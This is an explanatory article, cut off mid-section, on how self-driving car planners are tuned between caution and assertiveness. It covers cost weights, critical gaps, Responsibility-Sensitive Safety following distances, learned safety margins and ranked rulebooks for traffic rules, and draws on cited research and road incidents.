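# Cautious or assertive: how self-driving cars are tuned between avoiding injuries and keeping to traffic norms

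## What is being tuned, and what can go wrong at each end

In a self-driving car, software does the steering, braking and accelerating. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Zoox, owned by Amazon, operate such cars on public streets in the United States. The planner is the part of the software that chooses the car's path and speed. A more cautious planner may leave long gaps, yield in doubtful cases and stop early, while a more assertive one may accept shorter gaps and take its turn whenever it has the right of way. Engineers adjust this style through the weights they put on different goals, the safety margins, the thresholds for braking, and the examples and rewards they use in training. Together, these choices make up the planner's setting.

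The setting affects how often people get hurt and how often the car breaks traffic norms, the written and unwritten expectations that road users have of one another. In the middle of the range, more caution roughly means fewer injuries but more delay, and more assertiveness means the reverse. This pattern doesn't hold towards the ends, because a very cautious car can cause injuries by braking for no good reason, and it also breaks norms by getting in other people's way.

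### From sensors to steering

*Learn More*, from the public-education site Let's Talk Autonomous Driving, divides driving into four questions: where am I, what is around me, what will happen next, and what should I do? Engineers can build in caution at each step.

The first two concern sensing. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes combining three kinds of sensor. Cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and radar tracks speed through rain and fog. A detailed stored map shows kerbs, lanes and crossings. Sensor data are noisy, so engineers have to decide how much evidence the software needs before it treats a faint signal as a solid object. A low threshold makes the car brake for drifting plastic bags, while a high one may cause it to miss a person.

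Prediction comes next, forecasting where everyone else will be in a few seconds. The planner in *Long-Tail Prediction Uncertainty Aware Trajectory Planning for Self-driving Vehicles* (2022) used ten prediction models instead of one. In ordinary traffic, the forecasts were all accurate and close together, and the car drove much as it would have with a single model. In rare situations, where the models had little training data, a single forecast could be badly wrong, and a planner that relied on it had numerous collisions. The planner with ten models avoided these collisions by allowing for the spread among the forecasts. This made its driving somewhat less efficient, but mainly when the forecasts were poor.

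The planner then compares possible paths and picks one. *Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments* (2019) tuned this choice with a single number, an upper bound on the risk that the planner may accept. In a left turn at an intersection, a tight bound kept the car free of collisions but made it wait longer, while loosening the bound saved time but made the turn fail more often. Those failures came from wrong estimates of what other drivers intended, so how much a loose bound increased failures depended on how accurately the car predicted those intentions.

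Finally, the car carries out the plan, usually after a check. Waymo runs a separate layer of software that tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and blocks the ones that fail. Waymo also tells its riders that the car will pull over or, if necessary, stop in the road when the software determines that this is safest. Tuning determines how readily the car does this, just as it determines the gap the car leaves behind a lorry.

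Current cars combine these steps. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model that fuses the sensor data, predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own path. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo, Tesla and the start-up Wayve all now train their networks end to end, so an error in the final driving decision leads to corrections in every earlier stage. Much of the tuning therefore happens during training. Waymo, for instance, uses a second AI system, the Critic, to mark down driving that is unsafe, illegal, jerky or slow to make progress, and the planner learns from those marks.

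### Two kinds of norm violation

A rule violation is a breach of written traffic law, such as an illegal U-turn or driving past a stopped school bus. An obstruction is a stop or hesitation that holds up other traffic, transit or emergency crews. A car can do both at once, but it can also obstruct traffic without breaking a written rule, or break a rule without inconveniencing anyone. Counting traffic tickets therefore misses much of what annoys people about these cars.

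Written rules also differ in force. Ricci, Shergold and Parkhurst (2021), in *How should automated vehicles (AVs) interpret the rules of the road?*, point out that the UK Highway Code contains both MUST rules, which it is an offence to break, and SHOULD rules, which are advice that a court may take into account. When they wrote, only two uses of MUST concerned pedestrians and cyclists. Much of what pedestrians can expect from a car therefore rests on advice and custom, and a planner that only avoided committing offences could still push in where most drivers would wait.

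Law and custom can also pull in opposite directions, and in 2015 engineers at Google and Carnegie Mellon University were arguing over whether self-driving cars should keep to the speed limit when everyone around them exceeded it, as Insurance Journal reported in *Driverless Car Accidents Pile Up As They Obey Laws* (2015). Google's cars had been free to exceed it by up to 10 mph the year before, according to Road Safety GB's *Google's driverless cars designed to exceed speed limit* (2014), but by the end of 2015 Google was defending the limit while making its cars more assertive in other ways, as The Christian Science Monitor described in *Should driverless vehicles break the law to increase safety?*

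Both ends of the range produce injuries as well as norm violations. The clearest case of harm from caution is an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, into Zoox cars that braked suddenly and were hit from behind. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concluded that the cars had contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. Zoox conceded in its recall notice that the software "may have reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard". Four collisions are too few to give a rate, but they show that overcautious braking can contribute to injuries.

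Cautious self-driving cars were obstructing traffic before there was a robotaxi business. In November 2015, Insurance Journal reported, a police officer in Mountain View, California, stopped a Google car that was driving 24 mph in a busy 35 mph zone with traffic backing up behind it. The officer did not write a ticket but warned the engineers on board about creating a hazard. Caution does not cause every blockage, though. *'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'* relays one woman's account of being stuck behind two Waymos at an intersection for 50 minutes, and a driver behind them could not tell caution from a malfunction.

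The evidence of harm at the assertive end comes from simulation. *CounterPlay* (2026) tested driving policies whose aggression researchers could raise after training by changing an input. Raising it improved the original policy's overall score but also increased its at-fault collisions. Further training reduced this trade-off. The improved policy scored nearly as well halfway up the aggression scale as at the aggressive end, and its at-fault collision rate was 1.79 per cent at the halfway setting, compared with 1.92 per cent at the aggressive end.

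On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while officers cleared debris. Potter recounts in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a driverless Waymo edged towards an opening near the patrol cars, hesitated, and dropped back into line after officers closed the gap. Waymo has programmed its cars to drive more assertively in recent years, which may explain the manoeuvre, but the software may equally have failed to recognise a police blockade, which would be more a fault of perception than of driving style.

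| | Harm | Norm violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Cautious** | Zoox cars braked unnecessarily hard and contributed to four collisions, three with injuries, NHTSA found | A Google car at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone held up a line of traffic, Insurance Journal reported |
| **Assertive** | A higher aggression setting caused more at-fault collisions in the simulations of *CounterPlay* | A Waymo tried to get past police cars that were holding back freeway traffic, as Potter recounts |

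### Why there is no single dial

A chart of the trade-off has injuries per million miles on the vertical axis and obstructions per million miles on the horizontal axis. Each dot is one setting of a given car. The ideal is the bottom left corner, where both are zero, but no real car gets there. The dots that come closest form a curve called the frontier, or Pareto front. Assertive settings, with few obstructions and more injuries, are at its upper left end, and cautious settings, with fewer injuries and more obstructions, are at its lower right end.

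One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure, here the rates of harm and obstruction, and strictly better on at least one. The frontier consists of the settings that no other available setting dominates. Suppose setting A causes 2 injuries and 40 obstructions per million miles, B causes 3 and 15, and C causes 3 and 30. B dominates C, so nobody has a reason to choose C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so somebody has to judge whether one fewer injury is worth 25 more obstructions. Counting rule violations adds a third measure, and each added measure makes it harder for one setting to dominate another.

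With the car's abilities fixed, changing an undominated setting can only move it along this curve. Better perception or prediction shifts the curve towards the corner. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, separated the two effects in a simulated freeway. A car had to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost of four lanes within 1,000 metres, among drivers who ranged from timid to aggressive. Each planner earned a reward of 1 for reaching the lane and lost λ whenever any vehicle had to brake hard, and λ again whenever any vehicle became unusually slow. A large λ made the planner cautious and a small one made it assertive. They traced each planner's curve by running 5,000 simulations at each of five values of λ, from 0.5 to 8.

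The planners differed in how they modelled other drivers. One treated every driver as average. It usually reached the lane but caused many unsafe situations. Another treated differences between drivers as random noise. It could be very safe, but it reached the lane in at most 80 per cent of runs. A third estimated each driver's temperament from their behaviour and planned accordingly. Compared with the first two, it typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by half. Changing λ could not have given the other planners that improvement. The simulated drivers followed known formulas and could not crash, so the size of the gain may not carry over to real roads. The safety score also partly measured obstruction, because it counted slow driving as unsafe.

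The same experiment unintentionally produced dominated settings. For two of the simpler planners, the curve bent back on itself at one point, so that putting more weight on safety did not make the car safer. Sunberg and Kochenderfer attribute this to the more cautious car staying on the road longer and so meeting more situations that its poor model of other drivers could not predict. Hard braking per kilometre fell, but the extra exposure could outweigh that gain over a whole trip.

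Weights like λ also cannot reach settings that lie inside a dent in the frontier, whatever values are chosen. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026), which deals with driving rules that cannot all hold at once, instead caps every objective but one and optimises the one that is left. It repeats this for many different caps and discards the dominated results, leaving a set of ways to resolve the conflict.

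A better overall score does not prove that the frontier has moved. In *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained planners to make progress first, then to correct the unsafe habits they had picked up. On a standard benchmark, this raised two planners' combined scores, but neither planner improved on both progress and collision avoidance. The first planner's combined score rose from 90.2 to 91.8 and its progress score from 83.7 to 88.9, but its collision-avoidance score fell from 98.9 to 98.6. The second planner's collision-avoidance score rose from 98.1 to 98.6, while its progress score fell from 86.5 to 85.9.

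Self-driving cars seem to have plenty of room for improvement. *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (2026) scored recorded self-driving, moment by moment, on safety, efficiency and interaction with others. Only 43 moments, or 0.23 per cent, were undominated, meaning that no other moment scored at least as well on all three measures and better on at least one. The typical shortfall was largest for interaction. The low percentage probably exaggerates what better software could achieve, because high scores on all three may be possible on an open road but not at a crowded junction.

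Even when a car's planner becomes much more capable, designers still have to choose how cautious or assertive it should be. The better the planner, the more its behaviour depends on what designers program it to prioritise. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) noticed that as planners improved, their behaviour went from too conservative to too aggressive. Older planners predicted what people would do and kept out of the way. Newer ones also calculated how people would respond to the car, so they could cut in front of a driver when they predicted that the driver would brake.

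### Who chooses the setting

In a driverless service, the company chooses how assertively the car drives, and nobody inside supervises it. With driver assistance, the owner may choose a driving style but has to watch the road throughout. NHTSA distinguishes the two by who is responsible. At Level 2 of its scale, the system steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver remains fully responsible. At Level 4, the system is fully responsible within a limited service area.

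Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* is a driver-assistance system, and Tesla's manual states, "You are driving Model S at all times." The owner picks one of five speed profiles. Sloth, the default, stays under the speed limit, Chill keeps to slower lanes, and Standard follows the flow of traffic. Hurry and Mad Max drive faster and change lanes more often. The release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.15.7* warn that the speed the software chooses may differ from the limit, and that the driver is responsible for controlling it.

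The record of a supervised car reflects both the software and the person, because an attentive owner can brake when the software is too assertive and accelerate when it is too cautious. A driverless car has nobody inside to correct either mistake. If it stops in a traffic lane, it blocks that lane until the software finds a way to continue or somebody outside the car intervenes. A company that adjusts its planner can also change the behaviour of a whole fleet, whereas a Tesla owner who picks Mad Max changes the behaviour of one car.

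## Cost weights, accepted gaps and safety distances

Whether a company or an owner chooses the driving style, the planner receives that choice as numbers. These numbers are easiest to understand in a classical planner, where engineers define good driving themselves instead of having a neural network learn it from examples. The planner's style depends largely on the weights that set the relative importance of its goals, the shortest gap in traffic the car will enter, and the distance it keeps from the car in front.

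### Trading one goal against another

Several times a second, a classical planner generates many candidate trajectories, each of which is a path with a speed at every point along it. It gives each candidate a cost and takes the cheapest. The cost is usually a weighted sum, such as

J = w₁ × risk + w₂ × delay + w₃ × discomfort + w₄ × rule deviation

where engineers choose the four weights. Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the lane ahead, and the line in the middle of the road is solid. The car can wait behind the van or cross the line to pass it. Here are some invented scores for the two options:

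| | Risk | Delay | Discomfort | Rule deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| **Pass** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

With a weight of 3 on risk and 1 on everything else, the total cost is 3 + 8 + 1 + 0 = 12 for waiting and 9 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 16 for passing, so the car waits. If engineers double the weight on delay, the totals become 20 for waiting and 17 for passing, and the car crosses the line. The decision changes when the weight on delay reaches about 1.6. Raising it from 1 to 1.5 would make no difference here, but it might change what the car does on the next street. Without extensive simulation, it is therefore hard to predict how a small change in one weight will affect a whole fleet.

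Only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling all four would double every cost and leave the candidates in the same order. Engineers can therefore make a car more assertive by raising the weight on delay or lowering the other three.

A weighted sum also allows the car to break a rule when obeying it would cause a long enough delay. With the original weights, the total for passing the van is 4 higher than for waiting, so the car will cross the line once the expected delay grows from 8 to more than 12. A long enough delay could also lead the car to accept more risk. Engineers who don't want this can put a fixed limit on risk, or rank the rules so that no delay outweighs an important one.

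*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) describes a planner that combines a graded penalty for risk with something close to a fixed limit. The planner penalises each candidate trajectory for straying from the lane, departing from a target speed, sharp or sudden steering, and hard acceleration or braking. It also adds a penalty that rises steadily with the estimated probability of a collision, and a second, very large one if that probability exceeds 5 per cent. It then averages all the candidates, giving those with lower total penalties far more weight. A dangerous trajectory therefore has almost no influence on the result unless every alternative is about as bad.

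### Waiting for a gap

To turn across traffic or join it, a car needs a gap between approaching vehicles. The critical gap is the shortest one, in seconds, that a driver or planner will accept. Some planners store it as a number, while in the planner of Martinez-Baselga and colleagues it follows from the weights. In both cases, the critical gap determines how long the car waits.

Suppose that vehicles pass at random, q of them per second on average, and that the car needs a gap of t seconds. A fraction e^(−qt) of all gaps are long enough, so on average e^(qt) − 1 gaps that are too short go by first. These short gaps last 1/q − t/(e^(qt) − 1) seconds on average. Multiplying their number by their length gives

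mean wait = (e^(qt) − qt − 1) / q

Take q = 0.25, or one vehicle every four seconds, and a critical gap of 7 seconds. About 17 per cent of gaps are long enough. On average 4.8 shorter ones go by first, lasting 2.5 seconds each, so the car waits about 12 seconds. The same formula gives these average waits for other gaps and other amounts of traffic:

| Critical gap | Light traffic (q = 0.1) | Medium traffic (q = 0.25) | Heavy traffic (q = 0.5) |
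|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 1.5 s | 5 s | 17 s |
| 7 s | 3 s | 12 s | 57 s |
| 9 s | 6 s | 25 s | 169 s |

The wait grows much faster than the margin. If the turn takes 4 seconds, critical gaps of 5, 7 and 9 seconds leave margins of 1, 3 and 5 seconds. In medium traffic, raising the critical gap from 5 to 7 seconds adds 2 seconds of margin and 7 seconds of waiting, while raising it from 7 to 9 adds another 2 seconds of margin but 13 more seconds of waiting. Each increase in margin probably also helps less than the one before, since a car with 3 seconds to spare is already unlikely to be hit.

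The amount of traffic matters as much as the critical gap setting. A critical gap of 9 seconds is harmless on a quiet road, but in heavy traffic it makes the car wait nearly three minutes on average and holds up everyone behind it. A planner that uses one critical gap for all roads will therefore either take too much risk on quiet roads or hold up traffic on busy ones.

Real traffic doesn't arrive quite at random, because traffic lights release vehicles in bunches with long gaps between them. Some drivers also slow down to let a waiting car in. Actual waits can therefore be shorter than the formula's average, though individual waits can also be much longer.

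### The following distance in RSS

The theory is most developed for the distance to the car in front. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formal model that uses stated assumptions about how road users may brake and accelerate to calculate minimum safe distances. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology.

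"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues for a formal model because safety is hard to prove by counting accidents. Its target is at most one death per billion hours of driving, a thousand times fewer than human drivers cause. To show this statistically, a fleet would have to drive about 30 billion miles and start again after every change to the planner, which makes it impractical to test new settings this way.

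No car can rule out every accident. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, with others on all sides, can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore asked only that a car never cause an accident and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by others. This is their reading of the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm somebody. They broke it down into five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where the view is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

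The following distance comes from the rule about hitting someone from behind. In the worst case, the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as the assumptions allow, and the follower is slow to react. The calculation uses the speeds of the follower and the car in front, v_r and v_f, and four assumptions:

- **ρ**, the follower's response time;
- **a**, the most the follower might accelerate before it responds;
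- **b**, the least the follower will brake once it has responded;
- **B**, the most the car in front might brake, which has to be more than b.

During the response time, the follower covers v_r ρ + ½aρ². By then it is moving at v_r + aρ, and from that speed it needs another (v_r + aρ)²/2b to stop. Meanwhile the car in front covers v_f²/2B before it stops. The follower needs a head start equal to the difference:

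d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. Comparing the stopping points is enough because the car in front brakes harder. Once the two cars reach the same speed, the front one is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. So the cars are closest either at the start or once both have stopped.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The follower takes 0.5 seconds to respond and can accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, while the car in front can brake at up to 8 m/s². The follower covers 7.75 metres before it responds and reaches 16 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 32 metres to stop. The car in front stops in about 14.1 metres, so the safe distance is about 25.7 metres. If the follower brakes at 6 m/s², it stops in 21.3 metres and the safe distance falls to about 15 metres.

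Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each contributes:

| Assumptions | Safe distance at 15 m/s |
|---|---|
| Response 0.5 s, acceleration 2, own braking 4, lead braking 8 | 25.7 m |
| Own braking 6 | 15.0 m |
| Response time 0.3 s | 20.9 m |
| Response time 1 s | 38.1 m |
| No acceleration before responding | 21.6 m |
| Lead braking 6 | 21.0 m |
| Lead braking unlimited | 39.8 m |

Of these, the car's own braking is the one engineers can set most directly. The response time depends largely on the sensors and computers, and the braking of the car in front is outside their control. But they can choose how hard their own car should be ready to brake, up to what its tyres and brakes allow. The harder the braking they count on, the more closely the car can follow, so a cautious team counts on gentler braking than an assertive one.

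If the assumptions hold, neither car hits the one in front. But an emergency stop is harsher for passengers in the assertive car and gives the driver behind less time to react. The Zoox cars that braked too hard were hit from behind. The cautious car's longer distance, however, reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the required distance at 15 m/s, a lane carries about 1,760 cars an hour at the cautious setting and 2,700 at the assertive one.

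RSS also requires the follower to brake when the distance becomes too short. The follower has to start within its response time, brake at b or more, and continue until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Suppose another car moves in 20 metres ahead at the same speed. The follower has to brake if b is 4, but not if b is 6, because 20 metres is then enough. A cautious following distance therefore makes the car brake more often when others cut in, which is a nuisance to drivers behind it.

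Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought regulators should fix these numbers, because these determine what drivers may assume about each other. The values could differ between human drivers and computers, which respond faster, and between dry, wet and icy roads. The engineering standard IEEE 2846 adopted part of this idea in 2022. It lists the assumptions a safety model must include about other people's reasonably foreseeable behaviour in a set of common situations, but it leaves the values open. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, singles out the work on this standard among efforts to bring RSS into industry practice. His example values include a response time of 0.3 seconds, which alone shortens the distance at 15 m/s by nearly 5 metres. Cars from two companies could therefore both follow RSS and still drive quite differently.

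### Whether RSS is too cautious

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues didn't want timid cars, such as one that changes lanes only when the gap is so large that nobody else has to adjust. They expected such cars to confuse other drivers and block traffic. They conceded that RSS itself produces timid driving if engineers assume that other cars can brake too hard. If there were no limit on that braking, the follower would have to treat every car ahead as if it were already standing still, which would make normal traffic impossible. But if engineers assume too little braking, the safety guarantee fails whenever somebody brakes harder than expected.

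The values therefore have to come from outside the mathematics. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with permission to drive assertively, and it treats the line between aggressive and assertive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts. A slide presentation on the website of NIST, the US standards institute, likewise calls the unwritten rules of the road "flexible, culturally dependent", while recommending RSS to regulators as a benchmark.

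*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, to establish that RSS is both safe and optimal for cars driving along a lane. Anyone who finds the distances too long therefore has to dispute the assumptions rather than the algebra.

Footage of real traffic suggests that this argument has some merit. *Spatial-temporal risk field-based coupled dynamic-static driving risk assessment and trajectory planning* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses drone footage of weaving segments on two urban expressways to estimate the range of risk that drivers are willing to accept. In these segments, an entry ramp leads directly into an exit, so drivers joining and leaving cross one another's paths. Behind one car travelling at a steady 15 m/s, a follower within about 6 metres was taking too much risk, and one more than 18 metres back was overly conservative.

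By that measure, the RSS distance of 25.7 metres is too cautious and 15 metres is normal. If a car keeps the longer distance, other drivers will often move into the gap. But the comparison involves a single car, and drivers can accept a distance that isn't safe. At 15 m/s, a car following 10 metres behind takes two-thirds of a second to reach the point where the car in front began to brake.

Hasuo has a different complaint, that the braking RSS prescribes may be quite uncomfortable and fuel-inefficient. *Vision Zero* (2019), also from Mobileye, adapts RSS to cars with human drivers by using another braking profile (how the braking builds up over time). The guarantees still hold because the safe distance is calculated from whichever profile engineers choose, so they can look for a gentler or less restrictive one without giving up the proof.

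Steering could also shorten the distance, since the formula assumes only braking. RSS already requires steering in other situations. According to Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety*, a car should veer into the next lane to avoid an object that suddenly appears, even if this breaks the rules about lane lines, provided it doesn't cause another crash. If the planner could rely on such a swerve, the car would need less room in front, but only while the next lane stayed empty.

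### Risk limits and learned margins

RSS uses the same assumptions whichever car is in front. Some recent planners instead base their safety margins on observed driving, using either recordings of many drivers or the behavior of nearby cars.

Ma and colleagues used their footage to set a maximum risk. They collected 30 situations that were clearly dangerous, judged by the time left before a collision, and set the limit at the lowest risk value among them, which was 4 on their scale. Their planner divides the road ahead into half-metre squares for each moment in the near future and closes off every square where the risk is above the limit. It then chooses among the remaining paths using a weighted sum of efficiency, curvature and smoothness. It won't choose a path through a closed square, however much time that would save, but raising the limit opens more squares.

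Ma and colleagues tried limits of 3, 4 and 6 on the same merge from an entry ramp. At 6, the car made better progress but accelerated too sharply, both forwards and sideways. At 3, it was too cautious and lost time. A single merge shows the direction of the effect but gives little indication of its size, and none of how many more crashes a limit of 6 would cause. They suggest a higher limit for cargo vehicles with nobody on board, but people in surrounding cars would still face the extra risk.

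*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measured the drawbacks of different assumptions about other drivers. Its planner uses the reachable set of each nearby car, which is the area that car could get to in the next few seconds, given how hard it might accelerate, brake or move sideways. The wider the range of actions the planner allows for, the larger the set and the more room the self-driving car has to leave.

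Researchers tested three versions on a scenario from recorded highway traffic. A car in the leftmost lane starts moving right, pauses in the next lane, and then abruptly cuts across just as the self-driving car arrives. They ran each version 33 times, varying how far away the other car was at the start.

| What the planner assumes about other cars | Runs with a collision | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|
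| They will do what the forecast says | 27.27% | 19.86 m/s |
| They may accelerate or brake at up to 3 m/s² at any moment | 0% | 15.75 m/s |
| They will stay within the range of behaviour observed so far | 0% | 19.31 m/s |

Preparing for the worst prevented all the collisions but slowed the car by about a fifth. The learned range also prevented them all, and slowed the car by less than 3 per cent. The range starts at only 0.2 m/s² of acceleration forwards or backwards. Whenever a nearby driver does something outside it, the planner widens the range to include that behaviour. The car therefore gives an erratic driver more room than a steady one, much as an experienced human driver would.

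The planner also prepares two trajectories, one for normal progress and one as an escape route in case the other driver behaves differently within the learned range. Both begin with the same steps of 0.08 seconds each, and engineers can set how many steps they share. With up to 10, the car commits early and drives assertively. With 20 or more, it tends to slow down until the other driver's intention is clear. Engineers can also put more weight on the escape route, which makes the car slow down earlier and more noticeably.

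The learned range moves the frontier on the trade-off chart, since the car avoids collisions as well as it does with worst-case assumptions and is nearly as fast as with none. The evidence is still thin, because a true collision rate of several per cent could easily produce no collisions in 33 similar runs. The guarantee also holds only while other drivers stay within the learned range, so a driver who is calm for a minute and then does something wild can break it. The car came within 1.48 metres of another vehicle, compared with 6.53 metres under worst-case assumptions. Other drivers may well regard that as pushing in, even if nobody is hurt.

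Poor sensing removes most of the gain. When Yang and colleagues increased the sensor noise tenfold, the planner kept greater distances and its mean speed dropped to 15.9 m/s, about the same as with worst-case assumptions. A company's cars could therefore become more cautious in rain or fog even if no one changed the setting.

### Choosing a style by label or by phrase

Riders can't be expected to choose a number of shared steps, so other planners accept a label or an ordinary sentence and convert it into numbers.

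*Safe and Stylized Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving via Diffusion Model* (Pei, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner with three driving styles: aggressive, normal and conservative. The planner starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a trajectory, pushing it away from obstacles and towards a target speed. The push is strongest in the early steps, so that the path is roughly safe before the style affects its details. The planner generates several trajectories and picks the one with the lowest weighted cost for collisions, speed and comfort. The aggressive style's target speed is 1.1 times the speed limit, so choosing that style means asking the car to speed.

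On a benchmark of real driving data, with 100 as the best score, the styles came out as follows:

| Style | Avoiding collisions | Time to collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conservative** | 98.26 | 94.99 | 81.53 |
| **Normal** | 97.65 | 92.11 | 84.19 |
| **Aggressive** | 97.34 | 91.86 | 84.11 |

Switching from the conservative to the normal style brought more progress and less safety, as expected. Switching from normal to aggressive made every score slightly worse, so on these figures the aggressive style adds risk without improving any score. However, the difference in progress is tiny, and the benchmark adjusts its scores for progress and time to collision to the requested style, so scores for the three styles aren't strictly comparable.

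Martinez-Baselga and colleagues let riders say how they want the car to drive. A language model turns the request into a target speed and a whole number from 1 to 10 for each weight. The model describes the change in plain words, and the planner applies it once the rider agrees. "Be conservative" produced a target speed of 10 m/s, a weight of 4 on keeping to that speed and a weight of 6 on avoiding hard acceleration and braking. "I am running super late, be super fast" produced a target speed of 15 m/s and weights of 7 and 3, respectively.

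In a simulated merge into traffic, these requests made less difference than one might expect. The car averaged 3.14 m/s after the conservative request and 3.53 m/s after the urgent one, and merged in 10.4 and 10.0 seconds, respectively. The surrounding traffic set the pace, so hurrying could save little time. The conservative ride was no smoother either, as the car accelerated and braked about as hard on average as it did after the urgent request.

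Martinez-Baselga and colleagues tested a merge from a ramp in which another driver refused to make room, so the car had to yield first and then speed up. When they gave the language model a description that put safety before progress, the resulting weights got the car through, but it was slow to pick up speed afterwards. A second description, for a car that had already joined the lane and faced no immediate risk of collision, produced weights that made the car accelerate before it had finished merging, and it crashed. The heavy penalty on collision probabilities above 5 per cent, which the language model couldn't change, didn't prevent the crash. Switching from the first description to the second after the merge gave the car both safety and speed. The weights for fast driving were dangerous only because they were applied a few seconds too soon, so a planner with several styles also has to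 recognise reliably which one suits the situation.

*Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) separates the rider's wishes from the risk limit more clearly. The user sets a minimum probability of staying safe over the period ahead, and the controller allows only actions that keep the expected probability above it. A language model interprets requests about driving style within that constraint. In one set of tests on a simulated icy road, the minimum was 0.9 and the controller had to estimate the road's grip while driving. Two existing controllers fell below the minimum when they planned only a short way ahead, while the new one stayed above it.

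In further tests on icy roads, users first asked for an aggressive ride and then for a conservative one. The car then slowed by an average of 0.44 to 1.51 m/s, depending on which of three language models interpreted the request, and kept closer to the middle of the lane. It stayed safe in 96 to 100 per cent of runs, but with one language model the figure fell from 99 per cent in the aggressive runs to 96 per cent in the conservative ones.

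This may be because safety here meant staying within a permitted distance of the middle of the lane, and a more conservative request can narrow that distance, which makes the test stricter. The figures don't cover collisions with other road users or delays to them. A minimum of 0.9 may be enough for a demonstration on simulated ice, but it is far less strict than the one death per billion hours that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had in mind.

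## Ranking traffic rules so that the less important one gives way

A limit on risk deals with one requirement, but a car on a public road has to meet dozens, and sometimes it cannot meet them all. For example, the stopped delivery vehicle discussed earlier might be a truck on a two-way street with a double yellow line. The car must not hit anything, must not cross the line and should not hold up the traffic behind it. It can only wait or cross, and each option breaks a rule, so a planner that has to obey every rule has no solution.

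Speed limits cause similar conflicts where most drivers exceed them. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) points out that keeping to the limit and keeping up with traffic can each make a crash more likely.

Many rules are also too vague to program as they stand. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a base rule against crossing a solid line, with an exception for passing a stalled vehicle "if done with caution". Engineers still have to decide whether a truck counts as stalled while its driver delivers a parcel, and how far down the oncoming lane a cautious car must be able to see. They can rank the rules so that the car breaks the less important one when two conflict, rather than write an exception for every conflict.

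### What a rulebook contains

The standard way to do this comes from Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company that belonged to the car-parts maker Aptiv. Their definition has three parts:

- A **realisation** is one complete way the scene could play out, including the movements of everyone in it.
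- A **rule** is a function r that gives each realisation x a violation score r(x) of zero or more. Zero means full compliance.
- A **rulebook** is a finite set of rules with a pre-order of priority.

In a pre-order, every rule ranks at least as high as itself, and if rule A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. Given two different rules, one can rank above the other, they can rank equally, or they can be left unranked against each other.

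The ranking of rules produces a ranking of outcomes. A car may violate a rule more only if this lets it violate a more important rule less. Formally, realisation x is at least as good as y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y). Censi and colleagues proved that this order of outcomes is itself a pre-order, so it can never rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

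How each rule scores violations matters as much as the ranking. If a speeding rule scores 1 for any speed above the limit, a car that has to exceed the limit for a moment can't improve its score by slowing down again. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess. For collisions, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a crash still brakes.

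### Three responses to the stopped truck

The car behind the truck can wait. It can also hang back until it sees far enough down the oncoming lane, and then cross the line. Or it can pull out at once from close behind the truck, which hides any oncoming traffic. Here are some invented scores:

| | Collisions per million manoeuvres | Delay | Time over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0 | 600 s | 0 s |
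| **Cross with a clear view** | 1 | 20 s | 6 s |
| **Cross with a poor view** | 200 | 5 s | 6 s |

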